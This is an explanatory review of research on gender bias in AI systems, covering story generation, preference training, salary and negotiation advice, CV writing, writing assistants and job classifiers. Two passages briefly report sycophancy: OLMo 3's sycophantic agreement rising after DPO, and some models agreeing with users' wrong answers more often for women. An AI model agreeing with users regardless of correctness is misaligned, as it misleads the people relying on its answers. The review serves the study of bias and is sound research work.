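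If a few examples can determine a character's name, they could also determine the character's gender. The average gender balance across two million examples, many of them about maths or code, would then be a poor guide to gender in the next story. Hamilton and Mimno did not test this for gender, and Elias is usually a man's name, so their result does not explain why models favour women. But it weakens the assumption that a small skew in the data can cause only a small skew in the output.

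### Preferred answers

Preference training can also shift a model further than imitating the accepted answers would, because it trains the model on the difference between accepted and rejected answers. In UltraFeedback, both sets of answers leaned towards men, but the average imbalance was 12.8% for the accepted answers and 20.4% for the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed OLMo 7B Instruct towards women.

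A simplified case shows how that could happen. Suppose that two answers are identical except for the character's gender, and that a judge prefers the one with a woman in a share p of comparisons. If DPO reached its mathematical optimum, the result would be:

new odds of a woman = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If p is 52% and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.2, even though the judge has almost no preference. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, and real answers differ in many other ways. Still, the calculation shows why a slightly more balanced set of accepted answers could, in principle, turn a male-leaning model into a female-leaning one.

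For OLMo 3, much of the preference data paired an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, with a worse one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. If the large model wrote about women more often than the small one, training could have pushed OLMo 3 in the same direction, even if nobody favored answers about women. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a comparable effect for sycophancy, with OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubling after DPO. Gadhia and colleagues did not count gender in the preference pairs, so this explanation remains untested. Preference training raised the odds ratio only from 2.31 to 2.77, so it cannot account for most of the shift in OLMo 3.

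Reward models, which score answers during some forms of preference training, also show little sign of a general preference for women. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, most of them reward models. In the five they examined closely, the direction of the gender preference differed between models. Leading reward models also tended to favour stereotyped text about gender and professions, although they avoided stereotypes about race and religion. Training on such scores could help to preserve the order of jobs by gender, but it would not reliably make a model choose women more often. This is only indirect evidence about OLMo 3's DPO stage, which did not use these reward models.

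### Deliberate correction

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have tried to correct the shortage of women and overshot. They support this by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, an older model that did not have this kind of post-training and used male main characters in 82% of its stories. But the two models also differ in size, age and training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training or show what developers intended.

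Other evidence of intent is also thin. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study by Gillespie, who found that leading models often avoided giving a character in an ambiguous story a gender. Gillespie attributed this to deliberate interventions, but that explanation was speculation. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models declined to answer far more often than base models, especially about non-binary people. This suggests that post-training makes models more cautious about gender, but not that it makes them more likely to choose a woman.

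OLMo 3's developers seem unlikely to have deliberately corrected its assumptions about gender. The published list of training data covers about 2.15 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, and none of the datasets is described as a way to balance gender. The safety datasets make up about 5% of the total and mostly concern when to refuse a request. Another company's correction could still have reached the model through the answers from GPT-4.1, but nobody outside that company can easily check.

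### Why the two base models disagree

In most jobs, the OLMo 7B base model wrote about a smaller share of women than the workforce has, whereas the OLMo 3 base model wrote about a larger share. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 jobs partly by which gender the OLMo 3 base model assumed, which could have exaggerated its lean towards women. But the model also overrepresented women relative to the workforce in nearly all of the 84 jobs they had considered, so the choice of jobs is not the main reason for the lean.

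The difference in prompts is a more likely explanation. The sentence openings given to OLMo 7B did not draw attention to gender, while the prompt for OLMo 3 described a "personal narrative" and listed gender among the details to fill in. In ordinary text, a writer who mentions gender and ethnicity in this way may be more likely to choose a woman. Thaler and colleagues found that changing the prompt had little effect, but all of their prompts for the base model were short openings, so their result does not rule out that asking a model to choose a gender has a large effect.

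Comparisons between a base model and its later versions have the same problem. Thaler and colleagues gave the later versions of OLMo 7B full requests, such as describing a specific person who does a job, so some of the apparent effect of post-training could come from the change of prompt. Gadhia and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because they used nearly the same wording for every version of OLMo 3, and identical wording from supervised fine-tuning onwards.

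The studies also measured gender differently. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words, while Gadhia and colleagues used a language model to assign a gender based on the whole story. That model may have relied on stereotypes when a story gave few clues, which would exaggerate the differences between jobs. It is unlikely to have created the lean towards women, since it assigned the wrong gender to only 5.5% of the stories whose gender was known. Two of the four temperatures used for OLMo 3 were also lower than any used for OLMo 7B, and lower temperatures raised the share of women.

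Some of the disagreement may be real, because the OLMo 3 base model had already seen material that resembles post-training data. Before releasing it, the developers trained it on a further 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic and about 6% instruction data. They included this material partly to prepare the model for post-training. If it also taught the model to write about women more often, part of the shift happened before the first comparison, and the odds ratios understate the total effect of training on instructions and AI-written text. Running both sets of prompts on both base models would show how much of the disagreement is due to wording.

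## How AI writes about women and for women

Even when a model correctly identifies a worker as a woman, it can write about her differently from a man with the same job and record. Researchers have used paired tests to look for such differences in reference letters, interview answers, CVs and advice on pay. A few have also tested whether slanted wording affects the people who work with it.

### Agentic and communal wording

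In *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"* (2023), Wan and colleagues gave language models pairs of biographies that differed only in gender and asked for a reference letter for each person. According to *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), the letters portrayed men in more agentic terms and women in more communal ones.

Two letters can differ in this way without disagreeing about any fact. Here is an invented example:

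- "She led a team of six and finished the project two months early."
- "She was a warm and supportive member of a team of six that finished the project two months early."

Both sentences could be true of the same person, but only one makes her sound like a candidate for a management job.

The simplest way to measure the difference is to count words from a fixed list. *Led* would count as agentic, and *warm* and *supportive* as communal. Dividing each count by the length of its sentence gives 1 agentic word in 13 for one sentence and 2 communal words in 19 for the other. This method ignores context, though, so it would also count *led* as agentic in "she never led a team."

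A classifier can instead label whole sentences as agentic or communal. The agency score of a text is then the share of its sentences that are agentic, and the gender gap is:

gap = mean agency score of texts about men − mean agency score of texts about women

Hossain and colleagues used a classifier that was correct on about 92% of its test set, so it can detect differences between groups of texts but is less reliable for a single letter.

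Communal wording is usually meant as praise, but it can still do harm. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites research on human-written letters for academic jobs, in which communal terms were associated with worse hiring decisions. It also cites a study of ChatGPT's letters in which some prompts produced stereotyped wording and others produced the opposite.

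In one experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Claude model answered five common interview questions on behalf of applicants with female or male names, for 60 jobs. The answers for men were longer and contained more language about achievement and risk. The answers for women referred more to other people and to emotions. These differences were more common in male-dominated jobs, where lack-of-fit theory predicts that gender should matter most. Much newer models have since replaced all three.

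### Younger women with less experience

A language model that invents a CV can slant the facts as well as the adjectives. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan tested this in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025). They had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 CVs for people with typically female or male names in 54 occupations. The model made the women younger and less experienced than the men, as Reese (2025) reports in *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the CVs, it rated older men highest.

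The ratings may have favored men even without bias in the rating step. If a model gives an imaginary woman five years of experience and an imaginary man eight, an evaluator who ignores gender could still prefer the man. Hiding the names would not remove the stereotype, because it is already built into the years of experience. The risk is smaller for real applicants who supply their own dates and only want help with the phrasing.

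Guilbeault and colleagues found the same age gap online. In 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women looked younger than men, especially in well-paid and high-status occupations. Reese notes that the workforce generally has no such gap, so the images don't simply reflect who does these jobs. Nine language models similarly associated women with youth.

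This does not show that the models learned the pattern from the pictures. ChatGPT's training data is private, and Guilbeault argues that the pattern suggests a widespread habit of thought because it also appears in text, where nobody can see how old a person looks. Pictures and text could both reflect that habit without either causing the other.

### The ideal candidate

Employers can also ask a model to describe the person they should look for. In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the text of 114 LinkedIn job adverts and asked it to describe and draw the ideal candidate for each. The model made 71% of the candidates men. Every candidate for human resources jobs was a woman, and every candidate for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs was a man. In the pictures, women had more approachable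 postures and men more assertive ones.

This is surprising because chatbots mostly wrote about women when Chen and colleagues asked for stories about workers. But asking for an "ideal candidate" calls for a judgement about who suits a job, while a character in a story need not be good at anything. The mix of jobs also differed, and Italian job titles often default to the masculine, which may have influenced the model if the adverts used them.

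Ullasci and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its training data, but their experiment cannot show this because they did not measure that data. The 71% figure is a skew relative to equal shares.

They also reversed the task, giving GPT-5 profiles of 24 young Italian graduates and asking it to suggest a job for each person and describe them. The suggested job titles did not differ significantly between women and men, although with three answers per profile the test could have missed a modest difference. The adjectives did differ. The model tended to describe women as empathetic and men as strategic and analytical, a difference that an audit of the job titles alone would have missed.

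### Animal stories and neutral wording

A model can avoid some of these problems by not assigning a gender. Finkley and colleagues tested this with stories about talking animals, which have no job and no obvious gender. They asked six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Olmo 3, to continue the opening of a story about a bear, a mouse or one of five other animals. Nield (2026) reports in *'Virtually Absent'* that, of 23,800 stories, 2% had female characters, 41% had male characters and 57% avoided gender, usually by calling the animal *it* or repeating "the bear".

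The neutral stories make the male share look moderate. Among the stories that assigned a gender, 9,673 had male characters and 513 had female ones, so only about 5% were female. Suppose a model would make 95 of every 100 animals male and 5 female, but later training made it call 57 of them, chosen at random, *it* instead. That would leave about 41 males and 2 females, which is what the researchers found. A developer who tracked only the male share would see it fall from 95% to 41%, although males would still outnumber females by 19 to 1.

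The real models may not work like this. Nobody knows which gender the neutral animals would otherwise have had. If most of them would have been female, the neutral wording created part of the skew as well as concealing it. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias, but she calls this a hypothesis because most of the models are proprietary. Olmo 3 is an exception, and researchers could look for neutral wording in its published training data.

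Human writers also favour male animals. In an analysis of 300 popular children's books that Nield cites, male animals appeared twice as often as female ones, a much smaller gap than in the models' text. People given the same prompts as the models are a better comparison, because a book differs in many ways from a few sentences of machine text. These people wrote about female animals more often than the models did. They used the pronoun *they* in 3% of their responses, while the models used it twice in total.

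Neutral wording works well when a text is about one person whose gender is unknown, because it avoids a guess that could be wrong. It works less well for a collection of children's stories, where the complaint is that girls rarely see female characters, because replacing *he* with *it* doesn't add any.

GPT-4o and a version of Olmo 3 both leaned towards women when they wrote about workers, and both were among the six models in the animal study. Its results show that whatever the two models learned about workers in post-training did not become a general preference for female characters.

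### Advice about pay

Biased advice can affect a person more directly than a biased story. HR Dive reports that one in three of 2,131 adults surveyed had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate.

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what starting salary a user should request for junior and senior jobs in Denver. The models often named substantially lower figures for women than for men. The paper's main statistic is that 111 of 400 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference, but only 40 of the 400 compared women with men. For each job, the researchers made one comparison by gender, six between pairs of ethnic groups, and three between pairs of migrant types.

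The same paper found almost no bias when the models answered exam questions in the role of a woman or a man. When users asked whether their answer was right, some models agreed with women more often than with men, even when the answer was wrong. A test of knowledge would not have revealed this difference or the difference in salaries.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) provides stronger evidence, based on 86,000 requests for negotiation advice. In the first of two experiments, users stated their gender and asked an open question, and the recommended salary targets were $2,408 higher on average for men than for women. In the second, which indicated gender only through names and pronouns, all four models recommended more for men, by between $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) and $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

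The average gap in the second experiment was $5,820, but it depends heavily on one model. Each model answered 20,000 requests, so the other two must have had gaps averaging about $2,900. Born and colleagues put more weight on the gap's consistent direction than on its average size.

If two people's starting salaries differed by $5,820 and both got raises of 3% a year, the better-paid one would earn about $67,000 more over ten years. This assumes that both follow the advice and get what they ask for, which the experiments did not test.

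### Advice about everything else

A job offer also includes terms such as leave, working hours and shares in the company. In the open-ended experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. The second experiment asked the models to rank 25 terms by priority. In this selection of the results, an odds ratio above 1 means that a term tended to rank higher for women:

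| Term to negotiate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Shares or share options | 0.61 |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. These 24 differences are not independent, because moving parental leave up a ranking pushes other terms down. The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss. Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults whether each term suited a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver, and the answers correlated strongly with the gender differences in the rankings (0.71, ignoring the sign).

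Born and colleagues argue that the models were applying a group average to individuals, because the users had said nothing about their families or preferences. They accept that women may, on average, value flexibility more than men do, so the models might be predicting what women and men want. But they also cite research in which this difference shrank when people could see what family-friendly terms would cost them in later pay.

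### What women are supposed to ask for

The advice also fits prescriptive stereotypes, the beliefs about what women and men should be like. Women are expected to look after others and not be demanding, so the models bring up childcare and suggest asking for less. Men get the reverse, and a father who wants parental leave is less likely to be told that he could negotiate for it.

Advising a woman to ask for less than a man could sometimes be prudent, because people penalize women for negotiating on their own behalf and a lower target might spare her some dislike. But a model that does not explain this advice makes the decision for her, because she cannot weigh the risk of a penalty against the extra money without knowing that it would have given a man a higher figure.

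The experiments cannot distinguish a descriptive stereotype (a belief about what women want) from a prescriptive one (a norm about what they should want). A further test could have the user state her circumstances and preferences, for example that she has no children and cares mostly about pay. Clear information about an individual should override a descriptive stereotype, so if the model still recommended less money and more flexibility, a prescriptive stereotype would be a better explanation.

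Some women already use AI to manage the penalty. In Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it* (2025), an account executive says she runs her emails through AI because she doesn't want to seem "too pushy". An executive at an AI company says that when she asks Claude to revise a counteroffer, it instead nearly always pushes her to negotiate harder. These anecdotes are compatible with the experiments, because a model can make women negotiate harder than they would have alone and still have a larger effect on men.

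### Replies to the way women write

Users may also reveal their gender, or seem to, through how they write. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one with features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as *maybe*, *isn't it?*, *lovely* and *we*, and one without them. They then compared the replies of four models, all old or small by current standards.

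The requests in the style associated with women got less formal, easier-to-read replies with shorter words, most clearly for emails and job applications. According to the abstract, the replies were also shorter, but the word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. The replies did not differ in politeness or in a measure of how confident and authoritative they sounded. However, Van Koevering told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that in a separate test an AI judge mostly chose the replies to the style associated with men as more authoritative and competent.

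Many workplace emails would benefit from shorter words, so plainer replies are not necessarily worse. But they could hurt a job application if the reader expects formal language.

The models might just be copying the user's style. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies, and usually much less. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because replies also vary for other reasons, such as the email's topic, and the two styles may account for only a small part of the variation. If the styles explained 3% of it, copying could also explain only 3% and still cause the whole difference in the replies. In a more direct check, features such as hedges that carried over into the reply accounted for only part of the effect on a few measures.

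An example in the paper shows another possible cause. The model answers a direct request with the email straight away, but when the request begins "Let's compose an email together", it first writes a friendly introduction offering to help. Such an introduction would make the whole reply score as less formal, although the user would delete it before sending the email.

Adding a female or male name to the request had no effect, whereas names and pronouns were enough to change the advice in the salary experiments. This may be because the experiments used different models and very different tasks. A sign-off name is of little use in choosing the style of an email, but a lot of text connects gender with pay.

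Anyone who writes in this style, including men, would get the same replies. The result is therefore evidence of unequal treatment based on writing style, which affects women more only to the extent that they use this style more.

### Writing with a biased assistant

People usually edit what a model gives them, so they could remove a stereotype before it reaches anyone else. To test whether they do, Hossain and colleagues asked 123 students at an English-medium university to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns, and each student received one. Some students worked without AI, some with a neutral assistant, and some with an assistant secretly instructed to steer women and men towards stereotyped careers.

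| Help with writing | Agentic sentences, plans for men | Agentic sentences, plans for women | Plans with a stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71% |

The biased assistant roughly doubled the gap in agency, from about 12 points when students worked alone to 24. Nearly all of the change was in the plans for women. The students also suggested many more stereotyped jobs, meaning jobs in which more than 60% of US workers share the person's gender.

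Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping, since the gap fell to 3 points, but the evidence is thin. The gap shrank mostly because the plans for men became less agentic, and the share of stereotyped jobs was not significantly lower than without AI. Users of the neutral assistant treated women and men equally but still favoured male-typed jobs, suggesting them for about 60% of each group.

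None of the students who used the biased assistant noticed anything unusual in its suggestions. Each student wrote about only one person, so they couldn't compare its suggestions for women and men. Advice that a woman become a nurse looks reasonable until somebody sees that an otherwise identical man was told to become an engineer. Users who ask for salary advice have the same problem, because they see only the advice given to them.

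The experiment shows that students pass on a strong bias, but it doesn't show how much bias an ordinary assistant would introduce. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study of German students in which neither the assistant's suggestions nor the students' writing had measurable gender bias. They also cite a study of story writing in which suggestions that went against stereotypes did not cancel out the writers' own stereotypes.

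### Using suggestions to change a judgement

Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tried to use the same influence to help women. They showed 672 people the CVs of Jennifer and John, two equally qualified candidates for a financial analyst job. Each participant then wrote an evaluation of both with an AI assistant that suggested short phrases. The suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, they were neutral, communal (such as "friendly and approachable") or agentic (such as "confident in financial analysis"). Participants accepted about three quarters of the suggestions.

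| Suggestions for Jennifer | Salary for Jennifer | Salary for John | Gap | Chose to hire Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 | 41.5% |
| Communal | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 | 39.7% |
| Agentic | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 | 44.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that agentic suggestions eliminated the salary gap, because the remaining $356 was not statistically significant. But they tested the gap separately in each group and did not test whether it differed between groups. Half of the narrowing came from lower offers to John, whose suggestions had not changed. Communal suggestions also seemed to narrow the gap, which the theory does not predict. Chance could explain much of this pattern. The differences in hiring were not significant, and most people in every group preferred John.

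The suggestions most clearly affected how much people liked Jennifer. In groups of about 220, 126 people expected to enjoy working with her more than with John after agentic suggestions, compared with 149 after neutral suggestions and 158 after communal ones. More people trusted her to lead a difficult project after agentic suggestions (98) than after communal ones (75), though not reliably more than after neutral ones.

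This looks like the penalty for violating a prescriptive stereotype, and Liu and colleagues cautiously describe it that way. A simpler explanation is that people might like anyone less after writing criticism of them. When a participant began a critical sentence, the agentic assistant suggested phrases such as "takes charge too much" and "less attuned to others' needs". To show that the penalty applied to Jennifer because she is a woman, the experiment would have needed a group that received the same suggestions when writing about John.

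### A changed text and a changed mind

Both writing experiments lasted a single session, and neither measured what participants believed about women in general. A student who accepts a suggested career for an imaginary woman may just want to finish the task. Liu and colleagues did ask participants for their opinions of the candidates, but showed them their own AI-assisted evaluations at the top of the page while they gave their ratings. The ratings may reflect that text more than a new impression of Jennifer, let alone of women who work in finance.

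Reese describes another study by Guilbeault, in which people who spent 45 minutes with online images of occupations became more likely to associate certain jobs with one gender. This is some evidence of a broader effect, since the associations that changed were about jobs rather than one candidate, but the change came from pictures, not a writing assistant.

To test for lasting change, researchers would have to bring people back weeks later and ask them to judge a new candidate without AI help. The effect might well have faded by then. Liu and colleagues note that even meeting a successful woman in a male-dominated field can have a short-lived effect on stereotypes unless something reinforces it. Daily use of a writing assistant could provide that reinforcement, in whichever direction its suggestions lean, but a single 20-minute session cannot measure the effect of daily use.

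## How classifiers learn to sort people into jobs by gender

A classifier that sorts people into jobs learns from labeled examples, such as biographies marked *surgeon* or *nurse*. Training adjusts the classifier to match as many of those labels as possible. If gender helps predict the label, the classifier will learn to use gender, even though nobody programmed it to.

Suppose that 15% of surgeons and 90% of nurses are women, and that the rest of a biography makes *surgeon* 60% likely and *nurse* 40%. If the biography uses *she*, the odds of *surgeon* fall to a sixth of what they were (15/90), and its probability falls to 20%. If it uses *he*, the odds rise 8.5-fold (85/10), and the probability rises to 93%. Over many biographies, using the pronoun makes the classifier more accurate, but a woman needs stronger evidence than a man to be labelled a surgeon. Lack of fit has a similar effect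 on human evaluators, although the classifier relies on frequencies, not beliefs about what surgeons should be like.

### The biography study

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on real biographies. They searched web pages for text that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, deleted the first sentence because it named the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest.

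There were three classifiers. The simplest used only a list of which words appeared in the biography, another averaged the word vectors of those words, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order. For each occupation y, the recognition rate for a gender g is the share of its true members that the classifier labels correctly, and the gap is the difference between women and men:

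rate(g, y) = P(predicted job = y | gender = g, true job = y)

gap(y) = rate(women, y) − rate(men, y)

The word-list classifier correctly identified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points (the women's rate minus the men's). Across the 28 occupations, this gap correlated with women's share of the job at between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers. They tended to miss people whose gender was in the minority in their occupation.

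Some of this could come from real differences in the biographies, for example if female and male surgeons specialise in different operations. De-Arteaga and colleagues isolated the effect of the pronouns by removing first names and swapping *he* and *she*, along with similar words. The predicted job changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-list classifier, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the neural network. The word-list classifier labelled some female rappers as models, but stopped doing so when their pronouns were changed to male ones.

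The researchers also trained the classifiers on biographies without names and pronouns. Accuracy stayed roughly the same. The gender gaps shrank but still correlated with the share of women in each job, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.74.

### How a recognition gap compounds

A recruiter who used such a classifier to search for surgeons would find a smaller share of women than the profession has. Suppose there are 2,000 surgeons, of whom 15% are women, and the classifier correctly identifies 55% of the women and 70% of the men. It finds 165 of the 300 women and 1,190 of the 1,700 men, so women make up about 12% of the surgeons it finds. In the test data, women were 14.6% of all surgeons but 11.6% of those the classifier found.

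De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding, and it happens whenever the minority gender also has the lower recognition rate. The calculation counts only real surgeons, but a recruiter's list would also include people the classifier wrongly labelled as surgeons, who could raise or lower women's share.

The effect grows if each search starts from the results of the last one. With the rates above, women's share would fall from 15% to about 8% after three rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds and let the gap between the rates widen as women became rarer, which speeds up the decline. The decline is a risk of using classifiers this way rather than a forecast, because another employer may still find a female surgeon whom one search misses.

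### Amplification in image classifiers

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) compared the gender skew in a classifier's predictions with the skew in its training data. The classifier labelled photographs with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated the percentage of people doing it who were women.

Women were about 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the system's labels for new pictures. Women's share rose from 60% to 88% for *serving*, and men's share rose from 88% to 100% for *tuning*. For cooking, the paper's abstract instead reports the difference between women's and men's shares, which is 33% in the training data and 68% in the predictions.

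These are extreme cases. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points and occurred for slightly under half of the activities. It averaged about 7 points for activities in which at least 70% of the people were of one gender.

The system predicted the activity and the person's gender together, so it could use either one to help guess the other. It then gave only the most probable combination, which can exaggerate a skew in the same way as a language model that always picks the most probable word. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predictions to keep each activity's gender ratio close to the ratio in the training data, the exaggeration fell by 40%, while accuracy on a demanding test fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%.

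*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) points out that this measure doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. In a second set of photographs, men made up 70% of the people pictured with a keyboard, but 83% in the system's predictions. The system might have seen men and guessed that there were keyboards, or seen keyboards and guessed that the people were men. Only the first error resembles sorting people into jobs by gender.

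*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) tested what causes classifiers to amplify bias, using simple images whose skew the researchers could control. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the category the classifier had to predict. If the same is true of text, classifiers that predict jobs from biographies risk amplifying bias, because a single pronoun reveals a person's gender while their job is harder to infer.

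### Words that stand in for gender

Removing names and pronouns from a biography leaves other words that indicate gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a separate classifier to guess gender from biographies without names and pronouns, using equal numbers of women and men from each job. Its accuracy reached 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most useful words included *women*, *husband* and *mother*. The neural network that predicted jobs also gave more weight to *women* when the biographies had no pronouns.

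Hiding pronouns only during training can make a classifier rely on them more when it later sees them. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave biographies containing *she* to a network trained without pronouns, it put more weight on the word than a network trained with pronouns did. Its training biographies had never contained *she*, but the word vectors it started from already linked *she* to other words about women.

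CVs have the same problem. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) studied 709,000 CVs sent to eight US technology firms. They paired women and men with similar experience, degrees and skills, then removed more and more information from the CVs and tested how well a classifier could still identify gender. The score below is the probability that the classifier correctly tells a randomly chosen woman's CV from a randomly chosen man's, so 0.5 is chance.

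| Removed from the CVs | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words (*waitress*) and hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

Terms indicating men included *scout*, *forklift* and *sergeant*. Terms indicating women included *ballet*, *volunteered* and *Wellesley*, a women's college. Some terms reflected style more than experience, such as *aggressively* for men and *collaboratively* for women.

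Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a program to predict which applicants got a callback. Removing terms did not hurt its performance until the gender score fell to about 0.7. Further removals did hurt it, presumably because they deleted information about the applicants' qualifications. The low scores at the bottom of the table probably overstate how well gender was hidden, because the researchers did not retrain BigBird after removing the terms, and a newly trained classifier might have detected gender from other words.

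Language models can also add words to a CV that hint at the person's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 real job-seekers' profiles, paired each with 40 female and male names, and asked for a CV in German. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still tell which CVs had been written for women, with 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. Since the same profiles were used for women and men, the models had introduced the difference.

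*Fachkraft* is not a stereotype about women, and CVs for women and men did not differ consistently in agentic and communal wording. The word *Fachkraft* would matter only if a screening program had learned to treat it differently, which Leininger and colleagues did not test.

### Amazon's CV-rating tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known example of a classifier using stand-in words. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five unnamed people who knew the project. From 2014, Amazon built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs. These CVs had been submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

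By 2015, the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word *women's*, as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, including *executed* and *captured*.

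Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would be neutral towards others. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

It is unclear how much the tool affected real applicants. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin gives no figures for how much the tool lowered women's ratings or how many women it affected.

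The report also does not specify what the models learned to predict. Parasurama and Sedoc write that the tool learned from past hiring that men were more likely to get the job, whereas Dastin mentions only the CVs submitted. A shortage of female applicants would not by itself make the word *women's* lower an applicant's rating. If Amazon had hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women who applied, the word would not have helped to predict who was hired. It could have counted against applicants if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or if the tool rated people by how closely they resembled a typical past applicant.

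### Why a biased classifier can look accurate

A classifier trained on biased hiring decisions can score well by repeating the bias. Such decisions are judgements, whereas a job title in a biography is usually a fact. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women applied to a company, and that 30% of each group were qualified. Managers hired all 270 qualified men but only 15 of the 30 qualified women. A classifier that copied these decisions exactly would be 100% accurate on the company's records. For one that chose every qualified applicant, the 15 qualified women whom managers rejected would count as errors. Its accuracy would be 98.5%, so a company that selected the more accurate classifier would get the biased one.

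Even testing a classifier against correct labels may reveal little about errors in its training labels. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, deliberately corrupted the training labels for one group in several datasets. In data on credit-card customers, this lowered accuracy on the correct labels only from 81.9% to 80.1%, but widened the gap between women's and men's predicted default rates from 0.7 to 10.5 percentage points. Accuracy was a better warning in data on whether drivers would accept a coupon, where the same kind of corruption cut it from 74% to 66%.

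### The biography test on newer models

Language models can attempt the biography test without training on labelled biographies, because a prompt can list the possible jobs. Kher and colleagues tried this with 16 open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The most accurate, Gemma 2 9B, was right 74.6% of the time. For the mix of jobs it predicted for women to match the mix it predicted for men, 23.5% of the women would have needed a different prediction. Even a perfect classifier would show a difference, because the women and men in the data have different jobs, so this figure is not a direct measure of bias.

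*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports recognition rates, which avoid that problem. Llama 3.1 was right about 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men, so it might seem to favour women. But the root mean square of the gaps in individual jobs was 28.5 percentage points:

root mean square gap = √(average of gap(y)² over all jobs)

Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. If a model recognised women 30 points more often in one job and 30 points less often in another, the average gap would be zero, but the root mean square would be 30. The overall advantage for women is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would recognise female surgeons.

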